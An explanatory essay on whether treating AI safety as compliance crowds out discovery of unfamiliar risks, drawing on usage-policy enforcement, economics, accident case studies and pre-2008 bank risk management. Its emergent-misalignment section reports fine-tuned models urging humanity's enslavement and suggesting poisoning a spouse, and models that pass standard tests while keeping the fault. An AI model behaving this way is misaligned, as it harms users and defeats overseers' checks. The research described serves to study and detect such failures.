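# Does running AI safety as a compliance function neglect unfamiliar risks?

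## Enforcing known rules and searching for new risks

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that nobody intended. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, can pursue it in two ways. In policy enforcement, staff write rules, watch for behaviour that breaks them and act on what they find. In discovery research, they look for harms and failures that no existing rule, test or metric covers. A company can do both, but people disagree about what happens to discovery research when a company treats safety mainly as enforcement and its safety organisation comes to resemble a bank's compliance department.

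### The compliance function

A compliance function is the part of an organisation that makes sure, and can prove, that the organisation follows set rules, whether laws or its own policies. Banks have long had one, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) gives a standard account. Compliance staff advise senior managers on the rules, train colleagues, write manuals, test whether the bank follows its own procedures and report breaches upwards. They should be independent of the business they monitor, and should be free to report directly to the board of directors without going through their managers.

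The committee, an international body of bank supervisors, defined compliance risk as the risk that a bank will suffer legal or regulatory penalties, serious financial loss or a damaged reputation because it failed to follow the rules. The rules include industry codes and internal codes of conduct as well as statutes, and the committee told banks to observe the spirit of the law. But the definition covers only the bank's own losses from breaking these rules, so it excludes a practice that harms outsiders without breaking any of them. Compliance work is also partly forward-looking, since staff should examine new products before launch and sit on the new-products committee if the bank has one, but they are checking whether the product might break a rule.

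The European Union wrote a similar design into the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Very large platforms and search engines must set up an independent compliance function whose head reports directly to the company's management body. Its officers must ensure that the company identifies and reports systemic risks. The law names several, such as illegal content and harm to elections, but the duty covers "any systemic risks" that stem from the service. A compliance function can therefore have a legal duty to search for risks the law doesn't name. Keller (2024), a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that laws of this type were turning trust and safety teams, which write and apply platforms' rules on what users may do, into a compliance function.

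Compliance often sits beside, or inside, enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for identifying, measuring and controlling risks of every kind. AI companies have also added their own frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Such a test can serve as a launch gate, a required check that can delay or stop the release of a model or product. A listed risk is one that a law, policy or safety framework names, so that someone must test for it or report on it.

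### From a written rule to a banned account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists many things that people may not do with Claude, such as designing weapons, writing malware or running networks of fake personas. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company enforces these rules. Classifiers, which are copies of Claude each prompted or trained to recognise one type of violation, run alongside users' conversations. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. To detect images of child sexual abuse, software compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with databases of known material. Anthropic also uses human review and investigates patterns of violations across an account. It may then warn the user or close the account, and a banned user may appeal.

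OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a typical result. In August 2026 the company announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia, whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI treated the new campaign as a covert influence operation, a familiar kind of deception in which people hide who they are while trying to sway opinion.

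Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000 and successful appeals from 1,700 to 42,000, so the ratio of successful appeals to all appeals rose from roughly 3% to 11%. These figures show a great deal of activity, but they are hard to read as a measure of safety. The ban total covers breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions as well as dangerous misuse. More customers, more fake sign-ups or a stricter detector could each increase it.

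The child-safety figures show that enforcement can find new examples of a known harm. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects images not yet in any database. The classifier is valuable because it catches new material, but all of that material belongs to a category of harm defined long ago.

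### From an odd result to emergent misalignment

Research that looks for new risks has no rule to start from. One of its best-known recent results began as a study of something else, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts. In 2024 researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted to know how much language models can report about their own workings. They fine-tuned large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training the finished models further on a small specialised dataset. The first dataset consisted of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The fine-tuned model described its own approach to decisions as "risk-seeking", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

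The team next trained a model on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole but was not marked as unsafe. When the researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, it answered 40, although none of the training data was about misalignment. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, recalled thinking that the model might really be misaligned.

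Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, so it passed the kind of check a usage policy suggests, which is whether it turns down a forbidden request. The researchers then asked it harmless questions about wishes, boredom and what it thought of humans. The model answered that AIs should enslave humanity, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with her husband.

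The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code. Openly available models showed it too, so it was not limited to one company's models.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a later study of the same effect, reports that models trained on secure code did not turn broadly harmful, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause the effect. Jan Betley and colleagues also examined models trained to stop refusing dangerous requests, a failure the field already knew. Quanta Magazine reported that those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often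 than the original insecure-code models. The researchers had found a different failure, which they named emergent misalignment in a paper posted in February 2025.

The finding came largely from outside the big laboratories, though it depended on a model that one of them had built. The laboratories took it up fairly quickly. By June 2025 OpenAI had published its own tests, which suggested that bad training data can amplify a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, and that further fine-tuning can reverse the change. Anthropic has since used one countermeasure, inoculation prompting, in training its production models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The method presents bad behaviour in the training data as permitted, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. This history doesn't show that compliance work kept the laboratories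 from finding the effect first, because Betley himself called it "a totally accidental finding", and who makes an accidental discovery is poor evidence of anyone's priorities.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the standard questions from the original paper can fail to detect misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. At every mix up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The teaching examples, which were harmless in the original tests, also produced misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled the training data. The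 researchers acknowledged that the experiments were small and artificial, but the results show that a model can pass a test based on an earlier discovery and still have the fault.

### How the two kinds of work differ

| | Policy enforcement | Discovery research |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A written rule and a stream of user activity | An anomaly or a hypothesis |
| Output | Warnings, blocked replies, closed accounts, a count | An experiment, a concept, sometimes a new test or rule |
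| Time scale | Real time for a classifier, half a year for a public report | Months or years, with no promised date |
| Measure of success | Violations caught, errors on appeal | Whether others reproduce the finding and change what they do |
| Who asks for it | Regulators, auditors, customers, managers | Often nobody, until the result exists |

One team may both enforce known rules and search for new risks. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy, also groups conversations by topic to see how people use Claude, watches hacker forums and looks for misuse that its detectors miss. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic worked out that spammers could exploit it and built new detection. Enforcement records can also become research data. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic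 had banned for malicious cyber activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing catalogue of attackers' techniques, to assess how well the catalogue still fits. Anthropic also promises to revise its policy as it learns about unanticipated risks.

Much of this searching focuses on what users do to or with the model, but a model with emergent misalignment can behave harmfully toward an ordinary user. Someone who tells a chatbot she is bored has broken no usage policy, so anyone who began with rule-breaking users would have had little reason to look at her conversation.

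### Four kinds of neglected risk

After an accident, critics often say that a company missed a risk. That can describe four different situations:

- Unknown to everyone. Emergent misalignment was in this position until Truthful AI's experiments. Nobody could have written a rule about it.
- Known to researchers but on no list. From February 2025 anyone could read about emergent misalignment, but it stayed outside the rules and tests of every company that had not yet acted on the paper.
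- Listed but rare. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for biological weapons and tests new models for the relevant capabilities. In their *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described a major AI-enabled biological attack as something that may be possible within months or years. Staff must therefore prepare for it without a record of past attacks to learn from.
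- Listed but ignored. Bengio and colleagues reported a large increase in sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent. They judged the science of prevention comparatively mature, yet some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards.

A risk counts here as unfamiliar to an organisation if it is absent from the organisation's rules, tests and metrics. It may be unknown to everyone, or researchers or other people inside or outside the organisation may have noticed it. The same risk can be unfamiliar at one company and listed at another. A company may fail to handle an unfamiliar risk even when research isn't lacking, because an employee saw the problem but nobody acted on the warning. Passing a warning sign to someone with the authority to act on it is called escalation.

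Bengio and colleagues called for fast, exploratory testing before release to catch risks that developers are unaware of. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. More research into unknown risks would help developers find them, but it would do little to strengthen those incentives.

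### The question

The question is whether discovery research and the warnings it produces get less money, fewer staff and less of senior managers' time when a company treats safety mainly as compliance.

Some people think that running AI safety as a compliance function neglects unfamiliar risks, because mandatory and countable work crowds out the search for new risks, which is neither. Others think enforcement helps that search by providing data, budgets and authority. A third group holds that commercial pressure deprives both of resources, whatever a company calls its safety department. Still others think the usual failure is not acting on risks that people already understand.

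The most direct evidence that compliance crowds out the search for new risks would be a shift of resources, such as managers reassigning researchers to mandatory reporting, or a budget for open-ended testing that shrinks as the compliance budget grows. Records of managers setting aside a warning because it matched no rule or metric would also be evidence, as would a comparison of similar companies in which the one more focused on compliance found fewer new problems or found them later.

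It would count against the claim that enforcing known rules displaces the search for new risks if budgets for both grew together, if enforcement records revealed new risks, or if legal duties made a company search where it had not searched before. It would also weaken the claim if companies with hardly any compliance staff missed the same risks. A missed risk proves little by itself, since every organisation misses some. If the risk was already on the company's list, missing it was a failure of enforcement and cannot show that enforcement displaced the search for new risks.

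## Why enforcement might crowd out the search for new risks, and why it might not

A company with enough money could pay for both enforcement and discovery research, so anyone who thinks enforcement displaces discovery has to explain how. Economists and sociologists have described several ways this could happen, mostly in studies of schools, factories and public offices.

### A worker with two tasks

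Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the most precise account of this crowding out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which considers proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate, because rewarding one task also draws attention away from others. The harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a flat wage is best for the employer.

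The same reasoning applies to a safety employee who divides her effort between enforcement, e₁, and discovery research, e₂. In a simple version, which uses the algebra of the economics lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009), her effort costs her

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term links the tasks. If γ (a number between −1 and 1) is positive, work on one makes work on the other more costly, as when both have to fit into the same day. She receives a reward of b₁ for each unit of enforcement and b₂ for each unit of discovery. These can be bonuses, but also promotion, praise or her own interest in the work. She does best when one more unit of effort on either task costs her exactly what it brings in:

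b₁ = e₁ + γe₂

b₂ = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations gives her effort on discovery:

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²)

If γ is positive, a higher reward for enforcement reduces discovery. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the reward is 1 for enforcement and 0.5 for discovery. The top of the fraction is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so she does no discovery research, even though its reward is half that of enforcement. If the company cuts the enforcement reward to 0.6, her discovery effort rises to 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27.

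| Situation | Enforcement effort | Discovery effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0.5, γ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Enforcement reward cut to 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Discovery reward raised to 0.7 instead | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Two employees with one task each, rewards of 1 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One employee, rewards of 1 and 0.5, γ = −0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

If the company cuts the enforcement reward, it loses two units of enforcement for every unit of discovery it gains. Raising the discovery reward to 0.7 produces the same amount of discovery and loses much less enforcement. But the company would have to recognise good discovery work when it happens, which is difficult because most experiments find nothing and it may take years to learn which ones were useful.

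The calculation assumes that the employee decides how to split her time, that she responds to rewards and that the two tasks compete. The last assumption matters most. An investigator who reads banned accounts all day may notice a new kind of abuse that she would otherwise have missed. For her, enforcement makes discovery easier, so γ is negative. At γ = −0.5, the original rewards produce plenty of discovery, and cutting the enforcement reward to 0.6 would reduce it from 1.33 to 1.07. Much of the disagreement about compliance and discovery amounts to a disagreement about the sign of γ. That sign depends on the employee's own cost of effort. If the two tasks compete for her time, a reward for enforcement pulls her away from discovery even if the company benefits greatly from having both.

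The model also describes a single employee, but a company can divide the work between two. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the employer should then give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, so that it can reward the first strongly without distorting the second's choices. They also analysed bans on competing activities, such as personal phone calls at the office, as a substitute for rewards that an employer cannot set well. By the same logic, a company could protect discovery research by forbidding managers from borrowing its researchers to meet regulatory reporting deadlines.

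Assigning enforcement and the search for new risks to separate teams doesn't entirely remove the problem. If one manager splits a budget between the teams, and her bosses judge her on audits passed and deadlines met, she faces the same choice as an employee who does both jobs, but on a larger scale.

### The pull of the familiar

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on pay. He used "exploitation" to mean using and refining what an organisation already knows, and "exploration" to mean searching for new possibilities. Organisations need both, but the two compete for scarce resources. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often benefit another part of the organisation. Exploitation brings quick and clear results, so people get better at it, which makes it more rewarding still. March argued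 that an organisation can become very effective in the short run this way while destroying its long-run prospects.

His paper includes a computer simulation in which 50 people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. They adopt beliefs from an official code, and the code changes to reflect the beliefs of whichever people are more accurate overall than it is. When people adopted the code quickly, everyone soon agreed, and learning stopped with more beliefs still wrong than when they adopted it slowly. The final beliefs were most accurate when people adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly, because the code could improve only by drawing on people who disagreed with it. A safety department that trains every recruit in its rulebook during the first week may lose some useful disagreement in the same way. However, nobody in the simulation can observe the world directly or run experiments,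 which are the main work of discovery researchers.

Some evidence comes from industry. Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, followed paint and photography firms for 20 years, comparing their patents with their certifications under ISO 9000, an international standard for documented, audited quality procedures. Firms with more process management produced more patents that built on what they already knew, and these made up a larger share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploiting existing knowledge crowds out exploring for new knowledge, although a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the number of exploratory patents fell. A follow-up study, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, covered the decade in which photography moved from film to digital technology and found that heavier process management weakened firms' response to the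 change.

Like a compliance function, ISO 9000 relies on written procedures and outside auditors. But the certified firms were trying to make paint and film more consistently, and variation is mostly a nuisance on a production line. A rule against helping people make weapons needn't discourage experiments in the same way. March's theory also applies beyond compliance. Selling the current product is exploitation too, so discovery research could lose out to sales even in a company with no compliance staff. The management scholars Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes made a related distinction between preventable risks, which rules can control, and risks that need a different approach.

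### Compliance as display

Sociologists have been more suspicious of compliance departments. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. A school or hospital with the proper offices and procedures looks legitimate, whether or not they improve its work. To avoid conflict between its official structure and its daily work, it lets the two drift apart, which sociologists call decoupling.

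Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law. American employers responded to vague civil-rights statutes by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether discrimination had fallen. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described in *The Audit Society* how the spread of auditing leads organisations to reshape their work so that auditors have something to check. Auditors can easily check a log of completed tests but not a researcher's hunch that the tests miss something, which is close to Keller's worry about content moderation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) drew on Power in *Unsafe at any AUC* when they warned of people performing risk management as an end in itself.

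If an AI company's compliance work is largely for show, it could harm discovery research by using up money and by reassuring executives who might otherwise ask questions. But decoupling could also protect that research, because researchers might carry on undisturbed by the official structure, much as teachers do when an inspector's form has little to do with their lessons. So this theory gives only a weak reason to expect less research, though it does give a reason to distrust the paperwork.

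Legal liability gives companies a more direct reason not to look for new risks. If an internal study finds a harm, a court can order the company to hand over the documents. If the company sold the product unchanged, an injured customer can use them to argue that it knew about the harm, and American courts may award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a known danger. Liability discourages the search for new risks more than testing for listed ones, which companies have to do anyway.

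Courts also ask what a company should have known, which limits the benefit of ignorance. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, described a Colorado law signed that year. The law required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under a rule like this, ignorance is a better excuse for a harm that hardly anyone had imagined than for a familiar one, so the incentive to avoid looking may be strongest where discovery research would be most useful.

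### Three accidents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how even people who are neither reckless nor dishonest can come to regard departures from a safety standard as acceptable, after they repeatedly depart from it and nothing bad happens.

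Barkett and colleagues described four causes of drift. Pressure to deliver shifts the burden of proof onto cautious employees, who have to show that a launch is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no incident, both the model and the tests seem sound. The division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Outside overseers lose their independence, and in AI the developers write, run and enforce most of the checks. Since drift can happen while everybody follows the rules, Barkett and colleagues doubted that more rules or compliance requirements would be enough to stop it.

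Their evidence comes from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also included all three in their study of eleven cases, and classed them as failures of compliance.

On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, warned NASA that freezing weather could cause the boosters' O-ring seals to fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. This fits the theory of drift well, but it is a poor example of an unfamiliar risk because the people closest to the seals knew about the danger. It is also unclear whether NASA relied too heavily on procedure. Tkeshelashvili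 and Saade quote the presidential commission's view that NASA might have coped with the schedule if it had kept the "exactingly thorough procedures" of the Apollo programme.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a relief valve that stuck open. Operators had trained for the faults their instructors expected but not for the combination that occurred, and the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. Of the three accidents, this one best fits the worry about unfamiliar risks, because preparing for a list of known faults left the operators unable to recognise something that was not on it. But Barkett and colleagues also say that the plant's staff had for years handled small anomalies through informal workarounds without reporting them, and that actual practice had moved far from the formal procedures. The plant therefore had not completed every safety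 process.

The two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, faulty sensor data triggered a software system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers. This is the best of the three examples of a dangerous design passing through an official process. But Tkeshelashvili and Saade found that Boeing had not adequately informed pilots or regulators about MCAS, so the case shows a breach of the process as much as a weakness in it. Boeing also had strong commercial motives, because modifying an existing aircraft let it respond quickly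 to a rival Airbus model and spare airlines expensive simulator training.

These accidents are good evidence that a product can pass through a complete safety process and still be unsafe. They are much weaker evidence of crowding out, since none of the three accounts describes an organisation moving staff or money from the search for new risks to the enforcement of old rules. Barkett and colleagues chose the accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and did not compare them with similar organisations that had no disaster. They acknowledged that their evidence from AI companies is consistent with healthy learning as well as drift.

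They did propose a way to tell learning from drift. If a company is learning, it should revise its frontier safety framework after new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow its competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. They also recommended safety teams that can halt a release and that report outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping it. Their objection is to safety staff who lack power over launches, and a compliance department can be one way to provide that power. The Basel Committee asked for much the same independence when it described a bank's compliance function.

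### The case for mandates

Supporters of mandates argue first that the law gives safety staff power. Managers may ignore a research team's warning or cut the team when money is short, but they can't so easily cut work that the law requires. A compliance officer enforcing a statute can demand an answer, record a refusal and, in some companies, delay a launch. Enforcement also keeps staff in contact with what people really do, which can reveal new harms (a negative γ in the two-task model), as when Anthropic checked its banned accounts against a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

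Tkeshelashvili and Saade did not compare compliance with research, but their cases are the best historical material for this view. They sorted failures into three types:

- Institutional failures, in which executives never committed themselves to compliance or built the structures for it. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had no board of directors.
- Procedural failures, in which daily procedures or training didn't match the organisation's stated policy. Three Mile Island is one of their examples.
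- Performance failures, in which a person or an automated system didn't do what the process required. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company appears to have checked it less rigorously than usual, after earlier updates had gone well.

They also discuss OceanGate, whose Titan submersible imploded with five people aboard. The company had never put the vessel through the standard outside safety review, and it allegedly disregarded warnings. FTX and OceanGate did so little compliance work that it can hardly have crowded out the search for new risks.

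However, the study was designed to examine failures of compliance, so it was likely to find that compliance was lacking. Several of its cases involve fraud or the neglect of basic precautions, which a competent enforcer could have acted on without any research. The power to delay a launch is most useful after someone has found a danger. It doesn't make anyone look for one unless the law also requires a search, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does with its duty to assess any systemic risks. Tkeshelashvili and Saade themselves noted that AI lacks the settled definitions of safety found in finance or health care, so companies may release models that the rules don't clearly cover, which leaves a compliance officer with little to enforce.

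### The case for present harms

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were foreseeable, though people often think of them as freak events. In their account, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They think AI is going the same way. They describe the concern about existential risk from future AI as organised and influential, and they reject this framing when it draws attention away from systems already in use.

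One of their examples is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using their past spending on health care to measure how ill they were. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients had spent less than other patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Such harms are common enough to have a legal history. Tkeshelashvili and Saade describe hiring software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants, in breach of an American law against age discrimination. On this view, the neglected risks are already well known, and fascination with strange new failures draws money and talented people away from them.

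According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers in the health-care case were explicitly worried about bias. They still missed it because their choice of measure hid it. Someone had to question the measure to find the harm, which is discovery research on a familiar subject. Not every strange failure is speculative either, since researchers observed emergent misalignment in models that already existed. Testing the claim about lost attention would also require figures on how companies divide their staff and money. Counts of published research are a rough substitute.

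Kroll and colleagues also don't see paperwork as the answer to present harms. They list symbolic compliance, easily gamed standards, constant rushing and badly designed incentives as hazards. They would give safety staff senior positions and make room for habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". Such critics would also be useful to people looking for unfamiliar risks.

### The case for competition and leadership

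Others think a company's organisation chart matters much less than its leaders and the race they believe they are in. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His team did research, so an excess of compliance is unlikely to explain his complaint. The works on past accidents all support some version of this view. Tkeshelashvili and Saade wrote that one of the most prominent risks was favouring rapid innovation and market dominance over safety. Kroll and colleagues wrote that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX, and Barkett and colleagues included pressure to deliver among their four causes.

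The strongest form of the argument is that every safety structure works only as well as senior managers allow. A chief executive who wants to hear bad news will hear it from either a compliance officer or a researcher, but one who wants to ship next week can override the officer and defund the researcher. Renaming the department or changing its reporting line would then make little difference.

This view may explain too much, since after any accident someone can say that leaders should have cared more. It needs a prediction that could turn out false. It also understates how much organisations constrain well-meaning leaders. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer may sincerely want both tasks done and still get only one, because she rewards what she can measure. And an executive can't act on a warning that never reaches her, so reporting lines may matter even when her intentions are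 good.

### Telling the four views apart

Writers have interpreted the same accidents very differently, but the four views make different predictions about what happens inside a company before an accident.

| View | What the records should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement crowds out discovery | When mandatory work grows, discovery research loses staff, money or managers' time, and the company misses mainly risks outside its rules and metrics | Both budgets grow together, or companies with little compliance work miss the same risks |
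| Mandates help discovery | After a new legal duty, staff find more new harms, trace some of them to enforcement records and delay more launches | Staff meet the duty by testing only for listed risks, and their objections change nothing |
| Familiar present harms lose out to exotic ones | The serious failures involve harms already on the list, while resources move towards speculative risks | Well-funded work on present harms sits beside neglected warnings about new ones |
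| Competition and leadership decide | Both enforcement and discovery weaken before major launches or after a rival's release, and recover when the pressure or the leadership changes | Under the same leaders and the same pressure, a change of structure alters which risks the company catches |

Some evidence will fit more than one row. Suppose a rival's release leads a company to cut its safety budget, and the cut falls entirely on open-ended research because the law protects the rest. Competition would explain the cut, and compliance would explain why it fell on that research. So the size of the safety budget matters as well as how managers divide it.

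The reasons managers give for setting a warning aside can also help identify the cause. If a manager says the problem matches no rule or metric, that suggests that treating safety as compliance is hiding unfamiliar risks. Competition and leadership are the more likely causes if she accepts that the problem is real but launches anyway to meet a deadline.

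## Bank risk departments before 2008 and the Texas City refinery

In the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks built up departments to measure and control risk. Some of these banks still lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages, while competitors under similar rules lost far less. Researchers can therefore compare banks with one another, which they can't do with a single accident. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 is a different kind of case, in which managers took comfort from a low injury rate while a well-known danger grew.

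### Which risks rules can control

In enterprise risk management, a central team typically asks every department what could go wrong, rates each risk by its likelihood and the damage it would do, and names a manager responsible for it. The board then decides how much risk the company will accept, known as its risk appetite. By looking across departments, the team hopes to catch dangers that build up between them. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, employees at dozens of workshops a year voted anonymously on each risk and on the strength of existing controls, then argued about the results.

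Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, described Hydro One's workshops with approval, but complained that companies too often treat risk management as a matter of writing rules and making employees follow them. They sorted risks into three categories:

- Preventable risks arise inside the company and bring it no benefit. Examples are a rogue trader, a bribe or a breakdown in a routine process. Rules, internal controls and audits suit these risks.
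- Strategy risks are those a company accepts in pursuit of profit, as a bank does whenever it lends. Managing them takes people who will challenge the company's assumptions.
- External risks, such as earthquakes and recessions, are beyond the company's control. It can only try to imagine them and limit the damage.

Kaplan and Mikes called compliance "wholly inadequate" for strategy and external risks. They thought rules could make matters worse by encouraging a checklist mentality that discourages debate. They preferred the practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where a board of independent experts challenges the engineers' designs and sets aside money for problems. Less familiar work needs a larger reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked on Earth may need 50% to 75%. The laboratory has postponed or cancelled projects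 that couldn't cover their reserves.

They also applied their argument to the financial crisis. The banks that failed, they wrote, had "relegated risk management to a compliance function", whereas Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had strong risk departments and came through well. But at the failed banks they mostly describe risk managers who lacked power. These managers had little access to senior executives or the board, and executives routinely ignored their warnings. A compliance function of the kind the Basel Committee recommended would have had that access. The contrast also depends on the period considered. In 2012, the year the article appeared, JPMorgan traders in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, and US Senate investigators later found that a new risk model had roughly halved the portfolio's measured risk.

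The three categories don't sort risks by familiarity. Credit risk is a strategy risk, yet every bank lists it, and a routine process can fail in a way that nobody has seen before. Kaplan and Leonard (2020) came closer to the idea of an unfamiliar risk in *Novel Risks*, which covers dangers that nobody has thought of or seen before and that may arise during apparently routine operations. They argue that routine risk management is ineffective against such dangers and can leave managers believing they have already dealt with them.

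### Value at risk

Before the crisis, most large banks relied heavily on value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period in all but the worst cases. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $8 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one day in 100.

Banks often calculate VaR from recent history. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of mortgage securities and lists its gains and losses on them over the last 500 trading days. On the five worst days it lost $12 million, $11 million, $10 million, $9 million and $8 million. Five days are 1% of 500, so the bank takes the fifth-largest loss, $8 million, as its VaR.

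Then market conditions worsen, and the portfolio loses $50 million a day. Each evening the bank adds that day's result to its list and drops the oldest, which in this example always comes from an ordinary day.

| Bad days so far | Total loss | VaR that evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $8 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $9 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $150 million | $11 million |
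| 4 | $200 million | $12 million |
| 5 | $250 million | $50 million |

After four days the bank has lost $200 million, while its VaR has risen by only $4 million. Banks used more elaborate versions, but a measure calculated from past prices will respond late to a danger that those prices don't reflect. VaR also leaves out the size of the losses beyond the threshold. If the worst of the original 500 days had cost $3 billion instead of $12 million, the bank's VaR would still have been $8 million.

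American house prices had gone several decades without a general decline. Kaplan and Mikes noted that many banks assumed in their worst-case tests in 2007 and 2008 that prices would merely level off, and very few companies tested for a fall.

The biggest losses came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pooled bonds, often backed by mortgages, and divided the pool into slices. Losses fell on the lowest slice first and reached the top slice, called "super-senior", only after wiping out every slice below it. Rating agencies gave the super-senior slice their highest grade, AAA.

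An example shows why that grade was misleading. Suppose that every bond in a CDO keeps its full value until its mortgage pool has lost 5%, then loses value steadily until it is worthless at 10%. The CDO's lower slices absorb the first 40% of the CDO's losses. If every pool loses 7%, every bond loses 40% of its value, which wipes out the lower slices but leaves the super-senior slice untouched. If mortgage losses rise another three percentage points, to 10%, the super-senior slice is worthless too. Prices from years in which the pools lost 1% or 2% would not show this risk.

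In *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), the Senior Supervisors Group, with members from five countries, examined how banks had measured these risks. Some firms had assumed that super-senior slices would behave like top-rated corporate bonds, whose prices had historically moved little. When firms recalculated VaR with data from the turmoil, most figures rose by 30% to 80%, and some by 200% or more. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on fewer than one trading day per quarter, but the firms reported between two and sixteen such days in the third quarter of 2007.

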